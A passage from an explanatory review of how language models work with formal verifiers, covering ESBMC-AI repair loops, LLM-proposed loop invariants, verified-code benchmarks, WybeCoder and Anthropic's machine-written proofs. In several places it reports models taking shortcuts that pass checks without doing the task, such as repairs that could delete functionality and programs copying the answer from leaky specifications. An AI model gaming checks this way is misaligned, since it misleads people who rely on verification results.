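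ESBMC reported violations in 123 of 293 functions, or 42%. In 96 of these, the violation was inside ESBMC's simplified version of the C++ standard library, mostly in its models of strings and maps. Only 27 functions, or 9%, had a violation in the generated code itself. The researchers did not examine these individually, and some of the violations may occur only with arguments that the rest of the program would never pass. ESBMC could not check another 75 functions, usually because they called library functions that its models lack. Cppcheck found only style and performance issues in the same usable code, and no errors.

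Mahmud and colleagues also generated all the code a second time with a prompt that asked for secure, defensive programming. With this prompt, 7.2% of functions (10) had a violation in their own code, compared with 11.0% (17) without it. They do not treat the difference as an effect of the prompt because the counts are small and the two prompts produced different sets of usable functions. Blain and Noiseux also saw little change when they added security instructions to 50 of their prompts, with COBALT's rate falling from 64.8% to 60.8%.

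The study by Ma and colleagues described in the first section is closer to current practice because it tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real software issues. But its counterexamples violate specifications written for each issue, while ESBMC's built-in checks test every program for the same pointer errors and overflows. So comparing the study's error rate with FormAI's cannot show whether newer models make fewer of the errors that ESBMC found in FormAI.

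## Can a language model repair its code from a verifier's counterexample?

ESBMC-AI, a tool built by ESBMC's developers, gives ESBMC's counterexamples to a language model, prompts it for a corrected program, and runs ESBMC again on the result. In the largest evaluation, GPT-4o's first repair passed the second check for 41% to 96% of programs, depending on the type of error. Because a repaired program can pass this check but no longer do what it was written to do, the researchers also had people read the repairs.

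### The repair loop

Charalambous, Tihanyi and colleagues (2023), in *A New Era in Software Security*, presented the first version, which used GPT-3.5-turbo. It works as follows:

1. ESBMC checks a C program and finds a violation.
2. ESBMC-AI collects the violated property, the counterexample and the *stack trace*, which lists the function calls in progress when the error occurred.
3. It puts these into a prompt together with the source code and asks for the corrected code alone, without explanations.
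4. ESBMC checks the new version. If it passes, the tool returns it to the user.
5. If it fails, the tool adds ESBMC's new output to the conversation and asks again, up to ten times.

One program stored a word in an array of ten characters and read it with `scanf("%s", word)`, which overflows the array if the user enters a word longer than nine characters. Given ESBMC's output, the model changed the call to `scanf("%9s", word)`. The program now reads at most nine characters, which leaves room for the zero that ends a string in C, and it passed the second check.

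ESBMC's output can also reveal an error that the model misses. Charalambous and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a program that cubes 77 and squares the result. GPT-4's answer gave the square as 208,598,234,889 and wrongly stated that this fits into 32 bits. The correct square is 208,422,380,089, although the researchers describe the model's multiplication as correct. Once the prompt included ESBMC's message about the overflowing multiplication, the model switched to 64-bit integers and the program passed.

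### Success by type of error

The 2023 paper reports an evaluation on 1,000 programs of 20 to 50 lines, and ESBMC found violations in 536 of them. The paper also reports a repair success rate of up to 80%, but this figure comes from 20 randomly chosen programs with a `scanf` overflow, of which the model repaired 16. With a sample of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The model also repaired 14 of 20 programs with pointer or array errors.

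Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues published a new version of the study in 2025, using GPT-4o and 50,000 programs from FormAI, the collection described in the previous section. ESBMC found violations in 31,801 of the programs. The success rates come from a sample of 1,337 because people had to read every repair. The table shows results after one attempt, with rates calculated from the published counts. The paper gives slightly lower rates for `scanf` (90.40%) and addition (70.27%).

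| Error | Programs | Passed | Still failed | No verdict | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 4 | 4 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow in `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 8 | 7 | 91.4% |
| Buffer overflow in `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 13 | 8 | 91.3% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 8 | 10 | 86.5% |
| NULL pointer | 229 | 184 | 40 | 5 | 80.3% |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 52 | 16 | 5 | 71.2% |
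| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 83 | 13 | 48.7% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 65 | 4 | 41.0% |

The easiest errors to repair need only one extra check, such as whether a string is empty before the program accesses its last character. When an index could exceed its upper bound, GPT-4o and other models often just raised the bound by 1. In one program, ESBMC first reported that an index might not be below 80, and after the repair it reported that the index might not be below 81.

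When the model fixed a memory leak, ESBMC often reported the same kind of error on another line. The trace frequently led into library functions such as `strcpy`, whose code was not in the prompt. Mahmud and colleagues reran ESBMC on each violation to record its location, and found that most were inside ESBMC's simplified C++ library. A repair tool could also rerun ESBMC this way. A violation inside the library may come from a bad argument in the program or from the simplified library itself, and the model can repair only the program.

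The second check was also much weaker than the search that had sorted the 50,000 programs. That search used k-induction and up to 500 seconds per program. The repair loop ran ESBMC for at most 10 seconds, with a bound of 1 and no unwinding assertions, so that a programmer could get an answer while editing. A repaired program can therefore pass the check and still contain an error that appears only after more iterations of a loop.

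The models repaired 80–90% of errors when they had the counterexample and stack trace, but only 31–37% without them. The 80–90% range fits only the easier error types in the table. The comparison also does not show which part of ESBMC's output helps, since the name and line of the error may matter more than the concrete values.

There seem to be no published repair rates for ESBMC-AI with models released in 2025 or 2026, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The ESBMC survey by Dantas and colleagues describes the same loop with a model that can be swapped out, so the evaluation should be easy to repeat.

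### Repairs that remove a feature

ESBMC's built-in checks don't depend on what the program is for. The program `int main() { return 0; }` passes all of them, so a model could "repair" any program in FormAI by deleting its contents. For example, the program in the previous section adds two numbers, and deleting the addition would remove the overflow.

Even a sensible repair can change what a program does. With `%9s`, a user who types "extraordinary" gets only "extraordi" in the array. This is better than overwriting memory, but someone who needs long words would prefer a larger array. Tihanyi and colleagues show another program that reads a line and deletes its last character, which is assumed to be the line break. If the line is empty, the program writes to position −1. The repaired version deletes the last character only if it is a line break. The programmer almost certainly wanted this,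 but a human has to judge whether that is so.

In the 2023 loop, a repair counted as successful once ESBMC accepted it. For the 2025 study, at least three people with a background in software engineering reviewed each patch. They found, for example, that all 160 `scanf` repairs that had passed ESBMC also preserved the program's behavior. The researchers also measured *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent paths through a program. The average rose for all eight error types, as one would expect if the model had added conditional checks. Widespread deletion of code would have lowered the average, but individual repairs could still have deleted code.

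Tihanyi and colleagues consider an automatic comparison of the old and new programs infeasible, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. One could still do a partial check by running both versions on the same inputs, or by having a bounded model checker search for an input on which they differ, as Clarke, Kroening and Yorav did for C and Verilog. The search would have to exclude the inputs that triggered the original error, since the two versions should differ there.

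Other repair tools, such as ChatRepair, accept a patch if it passes the program's tests. Dantas and colleagues argue that verifying the patch gives guarantees that tests can't. But tests can detect a missing feature, which ESBMC's built-in checks can't, so using both makes sense.

### Guessing loop invariants

A model's mistakes do less harm if it supplies something that a prover can check completely. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, use a model to propose loop invariants, so that ESBMC can replace a loop instead of unrolling it. Their example, slightly shortened, assumes that n and k are not negative:

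```
i = 0; j = 0;
while (i <= n) { i = i + 1; j = j + i; }
assert(i + j + k > 2*n);
```

Since n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed bound covers every run. Suppose the model proposes the invariants i ≥ 0 and j ≥ i. ESBMC passes each candidate to Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, which tries to prove that the candidate holds on entry to the loop and that each iteration preserves it. Vampire can use invariants it has already proved. For example, it needs i ≥ 0 to prove that j ≥ i still holds after an iteration.

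ESBMC then replaces the loop with the assumptions i ≥ 0, j ≥ i and i > n. The last is the loop's exit condition. Together with k ≥ 0, the three assumptions imply the assertion.

If the model had also proposed j ≤ i, Vampire would have found no proof, because i is 2 and j is 3 after the second pass. ESBMC discards such candidates. Every invariant it keeps is true when the real loop ends, so the replacement can add states but never remove one the program can reach. If no state after the replacement violates the assertion, no state of the original program does either, so a wrong guess cannot produce a false proof.

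The proof above treats i and j as mathematical integers, as Bentley's midpoint proof did. In 32-bit C, j overflows once n reaches 65,535, so a separate overflow check is necessary.

Weak guessed invariants cause false alarms instead. With i ≥ 0 as the only invariant, ESBMC can return the counterexample i = 2, n = 1, j = 0 and k = 0, although j is really 3 when n is 1. Pirzada and colleagues therefore rely on the method only for proofs. They report that it greatly increased the number of programs ESBMC could verify, including some with unbounded loops that two other leading verifiers, SeaHorn and VeriAbs, could not.

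*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) found that models are better at producing the parts of an invariant than a complete one. Its tool, Loopy, collects many candidate parts and filters them with an algorithm called Houdini. Houdini assumes all the candidates together, removes any that fail, and repeats until the rest can be proved together. This can keep candidates that can't be proved one at a time. In the earlier example of a program that swaps a and b forever, Houdini would keep both "a is not 3" and "b is not 3" because the proof of each depends on the other.

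In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), models produced verified loop invariants in at most 49% of cases when they followed a series of guiding instructions.

### The 4/δ bound

A user needs to know how many attempts to allow, since each may fail. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) model the process as four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding invariants and solving the final formula. The system repeats each stage until it succeeds, then moves on to the next. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ.

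Let M be the number of attempts at one stage. M equals k if the first k − 1 attempts fail and the next succeeds, which gives the geometric distribution:

P(M = k) = (1 − δ)^(k−1) · δ

To find the mean, consider the first attempt. It always takes place, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and the stage starts over. So

E[M] = 1 + (1 − δ) · E[M], and therefore E[M] = 1/δ

Four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 8 for δ = 0.5. The paper assumes that δ is constant and that earlier attempts have no influence, but the upper bound also holds whenever each attempt has at least probability δ of success, whatever happened before. The first k attempts at a stage then all fail with probability at most (1 − δ)^k, and adding these probabilities for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on again gives a mean of at most 1/δ attempts per stage.

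A limit of eight attempts would often be too low, because eight is only the average, and about 36% of runs need more when δ = 0.5. The paper's formula for the probability of very long runs underestimates it. For δ = 0.5, the formula puts the chance of needing more than 17 attempts at no more than 0.006%, but the true value under the model is about 0.6%.

Dantas and colleagues report that 90,000 trials confirmed the bound. In each trial, a program added up four random numbers drawn from the geometric distribution, without calling a language model or a verifier. The average of 8.012 attempts for δ = 0.5 shows that the simulation works, but the trials did not test whether real systems behave this way. The researchers list tests with real models as future work.

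### Does the success rate stay above δ?

The paper illustrates realistic values of δ with published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88. These are averages over many tasks, while the bound requires a minimum success rate for the task at hand. Suppose a model repairs half of all programs immediately and can never repair the others. Its average success rate is 50%, which would suggest two attempts per repair, but it would retry forever on half the programs.

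Models sometimes repeat a mistake. A model that responds to every upper-bound error by adding 1 may never fix the error. Tihanyi and colleagues describe a function that is named MD5, after the cryptographic algorithm, but only shifts and multiplies numbers. Without ESBMC's output, even the most advanced model they tried still listed problems with the MD5 algorithm after ten attempts, instead of the overflow in the function. Feedback is not always enough, since TrustedCode received it and still failed ten times at bubble sort.

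The best data on repeated attempts concern overflow in additions, where a second attempt raised the success rate from 71% to 88%. The second attempt fixed about 12 of the 21 programs that the first had failed to fix, or 57%. If it had succeeded as often as the first, the overall rate would have been 92%, but 21 programs are too few to show that the success rate fell between attempts. The second attempt also often dealt with a new error. For example, in (A + B) × 1000, the multiplication can still overflow after the model has fixed the addition.

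The model also assumes that the system never loses a completed stage. In ESBMC-AI, however, a failed check leads to a new version of the program, which has to compile again. If every failure sent the process back to the beginning, it would need four successes in a row to finish. With δ = 0.5, that takes 30 attempts on average instead of 8.

Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the recent success rate and, if it falls below 0.3, clearing the conversation or making the model's output more random. Either change could stop the model from repeating the same answer. A system still needs a limit on attempts, because these changes would not help if the model cannot repair the program at all or the verifier always times out.

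## Can language models write programs together with their proofs?

Language models can now write short programs along with proofs that a verifier accepts, but their success rate depends on the input they receive and on the verifier. In the largest comparison, from 2025, models met 82% of the specifications written in Dafny and 27% of those written in Lean. In October 2026, Anthropic reported machine-written proofs about much larger programs, although people had written the programs.

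### Four different tasks

Published success rates often go under one name, "verified code generation", even though they measure different things. The division program from the second section can illustrate four tasks:

- **Proving given code against a given specification.** The model receives the program with its precondition and postcondition, and adds the invariant, the variant and any helper lemmas.
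- **Writing code for a given specification.** The model receives only the precondition and postcondition. It may divide in whatever way it likes, including the way that is easiest to prove.
- **Writing the specification too.** The model receives a sentence such as "divide x by y" and has to state what a correct quotient and remainder are before it can prove anything.
- **Proving properties of existing software.** The model receives a program that its developers wrote without verification in mind, and someone has to choose a property worth proving.

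If someone else sets the specification, the verifier is enough to judge whether the model has succeeded. But a model that writes its own specification, as in TrustedCode, may produce a successful proof only because the specification was easy to meet.

### Clover's consistency checks

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, proposed a way to judge an output when a model has written all of it. Clover works on three versions of the same function: the code, the formal annotations, and the docstring, which is a short description in English. It accepts the function only if all three agree in six checks:

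1. Dafny proves that the code satisfies the annotations.
2. A language model writes new code from the annotations alone, and tests compare it with the original code.
3. The model writes new code from the docstring alone, and tests compare that too.
4. The model writes new annotations from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove them equivalent to the original ones.
5. The model writes a new docstring from the code, and a model judges whether it means the same as the original.
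6. The model does the same starting from the annotations.

Suppose a function should return the larger of x and y, but its annotation requires only that the result be at least x and at least y. Correct code passes the first check, but so would code that returns |x| + |y|. A model writing an annotation from the docstring would probably also require that the result equal x or y. Dafny cannot prove the two annotations equivalent, so Clover rejects the function.

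Sun and colleagues hand-wrote Dafny programs of textbook difficulty, along with incorrect versions, and tested Clover on them. Clover accepted up to 87% of the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones. It rejected the other correct programs because a single failed reconstruction is enough for a rejection. It also found six faulty programs in MBPP-DFY-50, an existing human-written collection.

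Clover checks only that the three versions are consistent. If the docstring leaves out something the user wanted, the code and annotations can leave it out too, and all six checks will pass. A model may also misread an ambiguous docstring the same way each time it reconstructs code or annotations from it. Two of the checks compare programs by testing, which can miss rare differences, and two rely on a model to judge English sentences. The absence of false acceptances on textbook functions is encouraging, but one sentence can fully describe such a function, and few functions in large systems are that simple.

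### From DafnyBench to the vericoding benchmark

Loughridge, Sun and colleagues (2024) built *DafnyBench* to measure how well models prove that existing code is correct. They collected more than 750 Dafny programs, about 53,000 lines, and removed the invariants and assertions that help the solver. The model had to put back enough of these hints for Dafny to accept the program, without changing the specification or turning off the verifier. The best model at the time, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on 68%. Most of the programs came from public GitHub repositories, so models may have seen some of the missing hints in training.

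Two benchmarks from 2025 switched to Lean and tested more than earlier ones had. In *Verina*, Ye, Yan and colleagues wrote 189 tasks, each with a description, a reference program, a specification and tests. They scored code, specifications and proofs both separately and in combination. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 51.0%, but found a proof for only 3.6%.

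*CLEVER*, by Thakur and colleagues, contains 161 problems, each with two stages. The model first turns a description into a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that it meets the reference. The systems tested completed both stages for only one problem. An agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate on the second stage alone, at 8.7%.

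In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) returned to the simpler task, where the model is given a specification and writes the code and the proof. They coined "vericoding" in contrast to "vibe coding", where a programmer describes a program in English and accepts what the model produces. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications across three languages. Adding an English description to the specification made no significant difference, which suggests that the models could work out the task from the formal specification alone.

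| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it writes | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (2024) | Code and specification | Invariants and assertions | 68% |
| Verina (2025) | A description, with code or a specification in some tasks | Code, specification and proof, scored separately | 61.4% for code, 51.0% for specifications, 3.6% for proofs |
| CLEVER (2025) | A description, then a reference specification | A specification with a proof of equivalence, then code with a proof | 1 of 161 problems in full |
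| Vericoding benchmark (2025) | Specification | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |

Scores have risen quickly since then. Bursuc and colleagues report that newer models had raised the DafnyBench rate from 68% to 96%. In December 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had scored 96.8% on Verina. Gloeckle and colleagues doubt that this figure is good evidence of an ability to write programs, because many of Verina's specifications contain the answer and Harmonic's results could not be inspected.

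### Why the rates differ between Dafny, Verus and Lean

In Dafny, a model often only has to supply the right invariant, because an SMT solver proves the verification conditions. For the division program, the model would write one line for the invariant and perhaps another for the variant. In ordinary Lean, the model also has to write out the proof of each condition, and a single wrong lemma name or missing case makes the attempt fail.

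Verus also uses a solver, but it checks Rust code, whose integers have a fixed width. The model therefore has to prove that no addition or multiplication overflows, which is unnecessary for Dafny's ordinary integers because they are unbounded. Verus is over a decade younger than Dafny, so models have had fewer examples to learn from. Lean has plenty of public material, but most of it is mathematics.

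The vericoding percentages don't reliably rank the languages, because the task collections differ. The benchmark has 7,141 specifications in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, and the Lean tasks may be harder on average. Adding a solver to Lean and rerunning the same benchmark gives better evidence, and WybeCoder does roughly this.

### How WybeCoder builds a program and its proof

WybeCoder is named after Edsger Wybe Dijkstra, who argued for developing a program and its proof together. It uses Velvet, the verifier inside Lean described in the second section, with a language model in place of the human user. The model receives a specification and writes an *imperative* program, one that works by changing variables and arrays, along with its loop invariants. It also tries to prove any verification conditions that the solver, CVC5, fails to prove.

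The second section quoted the invariant of GPT-5's program for adding up fourth powers of odd numbers. With some names changed, some type information left out and two terms of the postcondition swapped, the whole program reads:

```
method sumFourth (n : Nat) return (sum : Nat)
  ensures 15*sum = n*(2*n + 1)*(24*n^3 + 7 - 12*n^2 - 14*n)
do
  i := 0; total := 0
  while i < n
    invariant i ≤ n
    invariant 15*total = i*(2*i - 1)*(2*i + 1)*(12*i*i - 7)
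    decreasing n - i
  do
    odd := 2*i + 1
    total := total + odd*odd*odd*odd
    i := i + 1
  return total
```

The line that starts with "ensures" is the postcondition, and "decreasing" introduces the variant. After two passes, the total is 1 + 81 = 82, and both sides of the invariant equal 1,230 (15·82 on the left and 2·3·5·41 on the right). The third pass adds 5⁴ = 625, which brings the total to 707 and both sides to 10,605.

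When the loop stops, i equals n, and the invariant gives a formula that looks different from the postcondition. The two agree because (2n − 1)(12n² − 7) expands to 24n³ − 12n² − 14n + 7. A school pupil could check this in two lines, but GPT-5's proof took 82 lines, probably because n is a natural number. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the result would otherwise be negative, so the usual rules of algebra do not apply without extra argument.

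Gloeckle and colleagues compared two ways of organizing the work. In the simpler one, a single agent writes the program and proof, reads Lean's error messages and revises, for up to 32 turns. Sixteen such agents work independently, and the task counts as solved if any of them succeeds.

The other arrangement splits the proof into subgoals. The system extracts each unproved verification condition as a separate theorem and gives it to its own agent, and the agents work in parallel. An agent that considers its theorem unprovable can ask for a change to the program or an invariant. For example, a missing assumption means an invariant is too weak, while an impossible conclusion means one is too strong. Each verification condition includes the name of the invariant it came from, so the system can reuse the proofs that still apply after a change.

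| Model | Verina, independent agents | Verina, subgoals | CLEVER, independent agents | CLEVER, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro did better with subgoals. The more elaborate system helped mainly on larger programs, where it kept making progress over hundreds of model calls. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reached 30.2% on Verina with independent agents, though on a smaller budget.

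These results support the view that a solver makes Lean easier for models. In ordinary Lean, Claude Opus 4.5 had found proofs for only 10% of Verina's tasks with 16 rounds of correction, while WybeCoder solved 55% with 32 rounds. The comparison isn't clean because WybeCoder also lets the model choose its own program, so the model can replace an awkward loop with a simpler one, which it couldn't do if it had to prove someone else's code. Gloeckle and colleagues saw models make such choices, such as building an array with a library function that appends entries even though the description required moving them.

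### What the 74% includes

The best Verina score counts 140 of the 189 tasks, but not all of them ended in a verified program. Some of Verina's specifications are impossible to meet, and the researchers let the model prove this instead. If P is the precondition and Q the postcondition, the model has to prove that

for some input x, P(x) holds and, for every output y, Q(x, y) is false

No program can then return an acceptable answer for x. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 12 specifications impossible to satisfy, which leaves 128 programs with proofs, or 68% of the tasks. The CLEVER score includes no such disproofs because Gloeckle and colleagues repaired the faulty specifications when they translated that benchmark for Velvet. Because of those repairs, the score isn't directly comparable with the rates from CLEVER's launch.

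*Specification leakage* affects the scores more. It occurs when a specification already contains a program that computes the answer. One Verina task is to count the numbers in an array that lie below a threshold. Its postcondition amounts to

result − count = 0 and count − result = 0

where "count" stands for a Lean expression that goes through the array and counts those numbers. (One equation would not be enough, again because subtraction stops at 0.) The model can copy that expression into its program, and the proof is then trivial.

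CLEVER tries to prevent this with specifications that a computer cannot run directly, but Gloeckle and colleagues note that a model can still recover the program from some of them. They instead left the specifications unchanged and required the program to compute its result with loops and simple operations. A language model judged whether each program complied. In one configuration, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the Verina tasks without this rule and 51.9% with it, so nearly a third of the apparent successes had depended on a shortcut. The researchers read the programs and confirmed that the remaining ones were imperative, although a model's judgment is a weaker safeguard than a proof.

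Some shortcuts remain possible. The postcondition of the program for fourth powers is a formula for the answer, so a program could skip the loop by evaluating the formula and dividing by 15, although GPT-5 did write the loop.

### Heapsort and the limits of WybeCoder

Sorting algorithms were about the hardest programs WybeCoder could handle. Given only a request for each algorithm, it verified selection sort, bubble sort and two kinds of insertion sort. Heapsort was too difficult at first. It arranges the array as a heap, a tree in which no entry is larger than its parent, then repeatedly moves the largest entry to the end and restores the heap among the others.

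Gloeckle and colleagues split heapsort by hand into three routines, one that restores a heap, one that builds it and one that sorts, and wrote a specification for each. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote and verified all three. It needed 215 agents for the first routine, 8 for the second and 134 for the third, which the researchers describe as somewhat inefficient. When quicksort and mergesort were split and specified in the same way, the system verified two of the three routines for each and failed on the hardest one.

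The heapsort proof is an advance over one-loop examples, since textbooks treat it as a difficult exercise. But the person who divides an algorithm into routines and states what each must do has already solved part of the problem. WybeCoder's programs run inside Lean, which manages memory automatically, so the approach does not yet cover C++ or Rust. The scores probably understate what the method could achieve today, because stronger models have appeared since the 2025 models it used, and Gloeckle and colleagues saw no sign that performance was leveling off as they allowed more computation.

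### How well models write specifications

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications separately from code. One of its examples is a function that sorts only the entries at positions divisible by three, counting from 0, so 9, 5, 6, 1, 2, 3 should become 1, 5, 6, 9, 2, 3. The specification requires that the output contain the same numbers as the input, that the entries at other positions not move, and that the entries at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on be in order. Without the first requirement, the output 0, 5, 6, 0, 2, 3 would also be acceptable.

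A verifier can't detect the missing condition, because a correct program also satisfies the weaker specification. Yang and colleagues therefore test specifications on examples. Their method, COINS, inserts a known input and output into the specification and has a language model try to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts the pair. A good specification must accept every correct pair, on average 756 per problem, and reject ten wrong pairs, which come from programs with small deliberate errors. If the model can prove that the specification accepts a wrong pair, the specification is too permissive.

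On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a common set of short programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 46 specifications that passed (28.05%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, at 1.22%. Much of the failure was in the proofs. When Yang and colleagues ran the procedure on specifications that experts had written and reviewed, even the best prover, again Gemini, could prove all the correct pairs for only 50 of the 164 (30.49%). A perfect specification writer would therefore have scored about 30%. Passing COINS is good evidence that a specification is sensible, but failing it is little evidence that the specification is wrong.

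Yang and colleagues make a similar criticism of CLEVER, where a failure may come from the specification, the program or the proof. By 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could write arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, while CLEVER's own check accepted 81.3%. In the cases that make up the difference, either the agent had interpreted the description differently from the reference, or its specification was right but the proof of equivalence was missing. Current models seem to write specifications quite well for short textbook problems, but those problems come with clear descriptions, and descriptions of real software are usually much vaguer.

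### Proofs about existing libraries

Developers rarely wrote specifications for the software that people already rely on. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several startups are building AI systems to verify such software. Clark Barrett, a co-author of *Clover*, helped found one of them, &Truth. Metz points out that software is much messier than mathematics.

Proofs about real software often concern a simplified model of it. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers began to verify the balance rules of Monad, a blockchain, before anyone had implemented them. Within a few weeks, an attempt to prove a property in Rocq exposed an error in the design. Because this proof did not cover the eventual C++ code, the engineers later had to prove that the function implementing the checks was equivalent to their model.

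Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, starts from the compiled program instead. The researchers used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries written by people. Claude changed library code only to repair bugs it found, so the study is evidence about verifying existing software and does not show that a model can write a large program and its proof together.

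The libraries are enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually runs open-source software on generated inputs. For each library, developers have written fuzz tests, small programs that pass a block of generated bytes to the library and fail if it crashes. These tests already define which function to call and what counts as a failure, so a proof only has to extend the check from the inputs tried to every input. The same change turns a unit test into a harness for a bounded model checker.

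EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote in Rocq. They establish that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Fuzzing could not cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. Rocq's kernel, which checks each logical step, accepted the proofs for 239 entry points. The work took a few weeks.

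Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proof. That is about 750,000 lines for each entry point and roughly a thousand times the length of the original proof of the seL4 kernel. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, because machine-written proofs about individual processor instructions are likely to be long and repetitive. But no human could review a proof of that size, which is why the proof checker's kernel matters.

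Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), puts the number in the hundreds. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer would be unlikely to find it, because fuzzers normally use small inputs that run quickly. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude patched the bugs and then proved the property for the patched code, so the proof gives no guarantee to users of older versions.

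The property also does not guarantee correct output. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the picture. Each proof covers only the code that its fuzz test calls, so a function that no test reaches may still contain errors. The 239 entry points exclude the targets that Claude could not prove.

The guarantees also assume a single-threaded program that includes all its libraries in one file and runs with a fixed amount of memory in a model of Linux. They assume a RISC-V processor, but most servers and laptops use other processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions. Because the proof is about compiled code, it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it applies only to that one compiled version.

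In a smaller project by zkSecurity, Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly directly, with no Rust or C source, and proves it correct in Lean. The programs are meant for virtual machines that publish cryptographic evidence of a computation while hiding its details. If something goes wrong in such a machine, the public data may not reveal the cause, so it is worth working hard to rule out bugs beforehand. The idea comes from a 2013 paper on writing assembly inside Rocq. The project's engineer had put off trying it because writing the proofs by hand seemed too laborious.

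EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components that were not already public. Anyone can run Rocq to confirm that the published proofs are valid. It takes more work to judge whether the models of Linux and the processor are accurate and whether each specification matches its fuzz test, because Rocq cannot check either. Anthropic has invited independent verification, but the EconoTimes article, published two days after the announcement, mentions no results from outside the two companies.

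## How are plans written by language models verified?

A plan is a sequence of actions that should lead from the current situation to a goal. Language models write plans as English instructions, as series of calls to online tools, or as *executable plans*, which are programs that call a robot's or agent's functions. Verifying a plan means showing that each action is possible when its turn comes, that the sequence reaches the goal, or that it never breaks a given rule. Researchers have done all three on small examples. The result is reliable only if the plan and the rule are translated correctly into logic, and several of the published examples contain errors in that translation or in the reasoning built on it.

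### Actions as Hoare triples

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family counselor who has to take three relatives, P2, P3 and P4, from a waiting room to a counseling room. The counselor can escort only one person at a time and must not leave P3 alone with either P2 or P4. This is the old puzzle of the farmer who ferries a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river.

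Each action has a precondition and an effect, which plays the part of a postcondition. For escorting P3 to the counseling room, they are

{counselor and P3 in waiting room} escort P3 {counselor and P3 in counseling room}

Everyone else stays where they are. A plan is a chain of such triples, and Hoare's sequence rule joins them: whatever holds after one action has to imply the precondition of the next. A fixed list of actions contains no loops, so nobody has to find an invariant. A checker can start from the initial situation and update it one action at a time:

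| Step | Action | Waiting room afterwards | Counseling room afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escort P3 over | P2, P4 | counselor, P3 |
| 2 | Return alone | counselor, P2, P4 | P3 |
| 3 | Escort P2 over | P4 | counselor, P2, P3 |
| 4 | Escort P3 back | counselor, P3, P4 | P2 |
| 5 | Escort P4 over | P3 | counselor, P2, P4 |
| 6 | Return alone | counselor, P3 | P2, P4 |
| 7 | Escort P3 over | nobody | everyone |

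Suppose a language model proposes a shorter plan, in which the counselor returns alone at step 4 and then brings P4 over. Every precondition still holds, and everyone reaches the counseling room after five actions, but P2 and P3 are alone together after the fourth. Checking only the preconditions and the goal would not catch this, so the checker also needs a rule that applies to every state between the start and the goal.

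### Contracts for tool calls

An agent that uses online tools usually picks its next action after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, check each call separately instead. Their system gives every tool t a contract {P} t {Q} and keeps a state S, a table of facts in which each entry has a name, a value and a type. A call goes through five steps:

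1. The language model signals that it needs a tool, and a search picks the most relevant candidates from the collection.
2. A ranking model gives each candidate a probability.
3. ToolGate sets the probability to zero for every tool whose precondition is false in S. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1 and draws a tool at random according to them.
4. The tool runs and returns a result.
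5. ToolGate checks the result against the postcondition, which can restrict its structure, types and range of values. If the result passes, ToolGate adds it to S and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result and leaves S unchanged.

In symbols, with the bracket equal to 1 if the precondition holds and 0 if it does not, step 3 computes

p*(t) = p(t) · [S satisfies P of t] / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

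If the ranking gives three tools 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the top tool's precondition fails, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. If every precondition fails, the formula divides zero by zero, so an implementation must handle that case separately.

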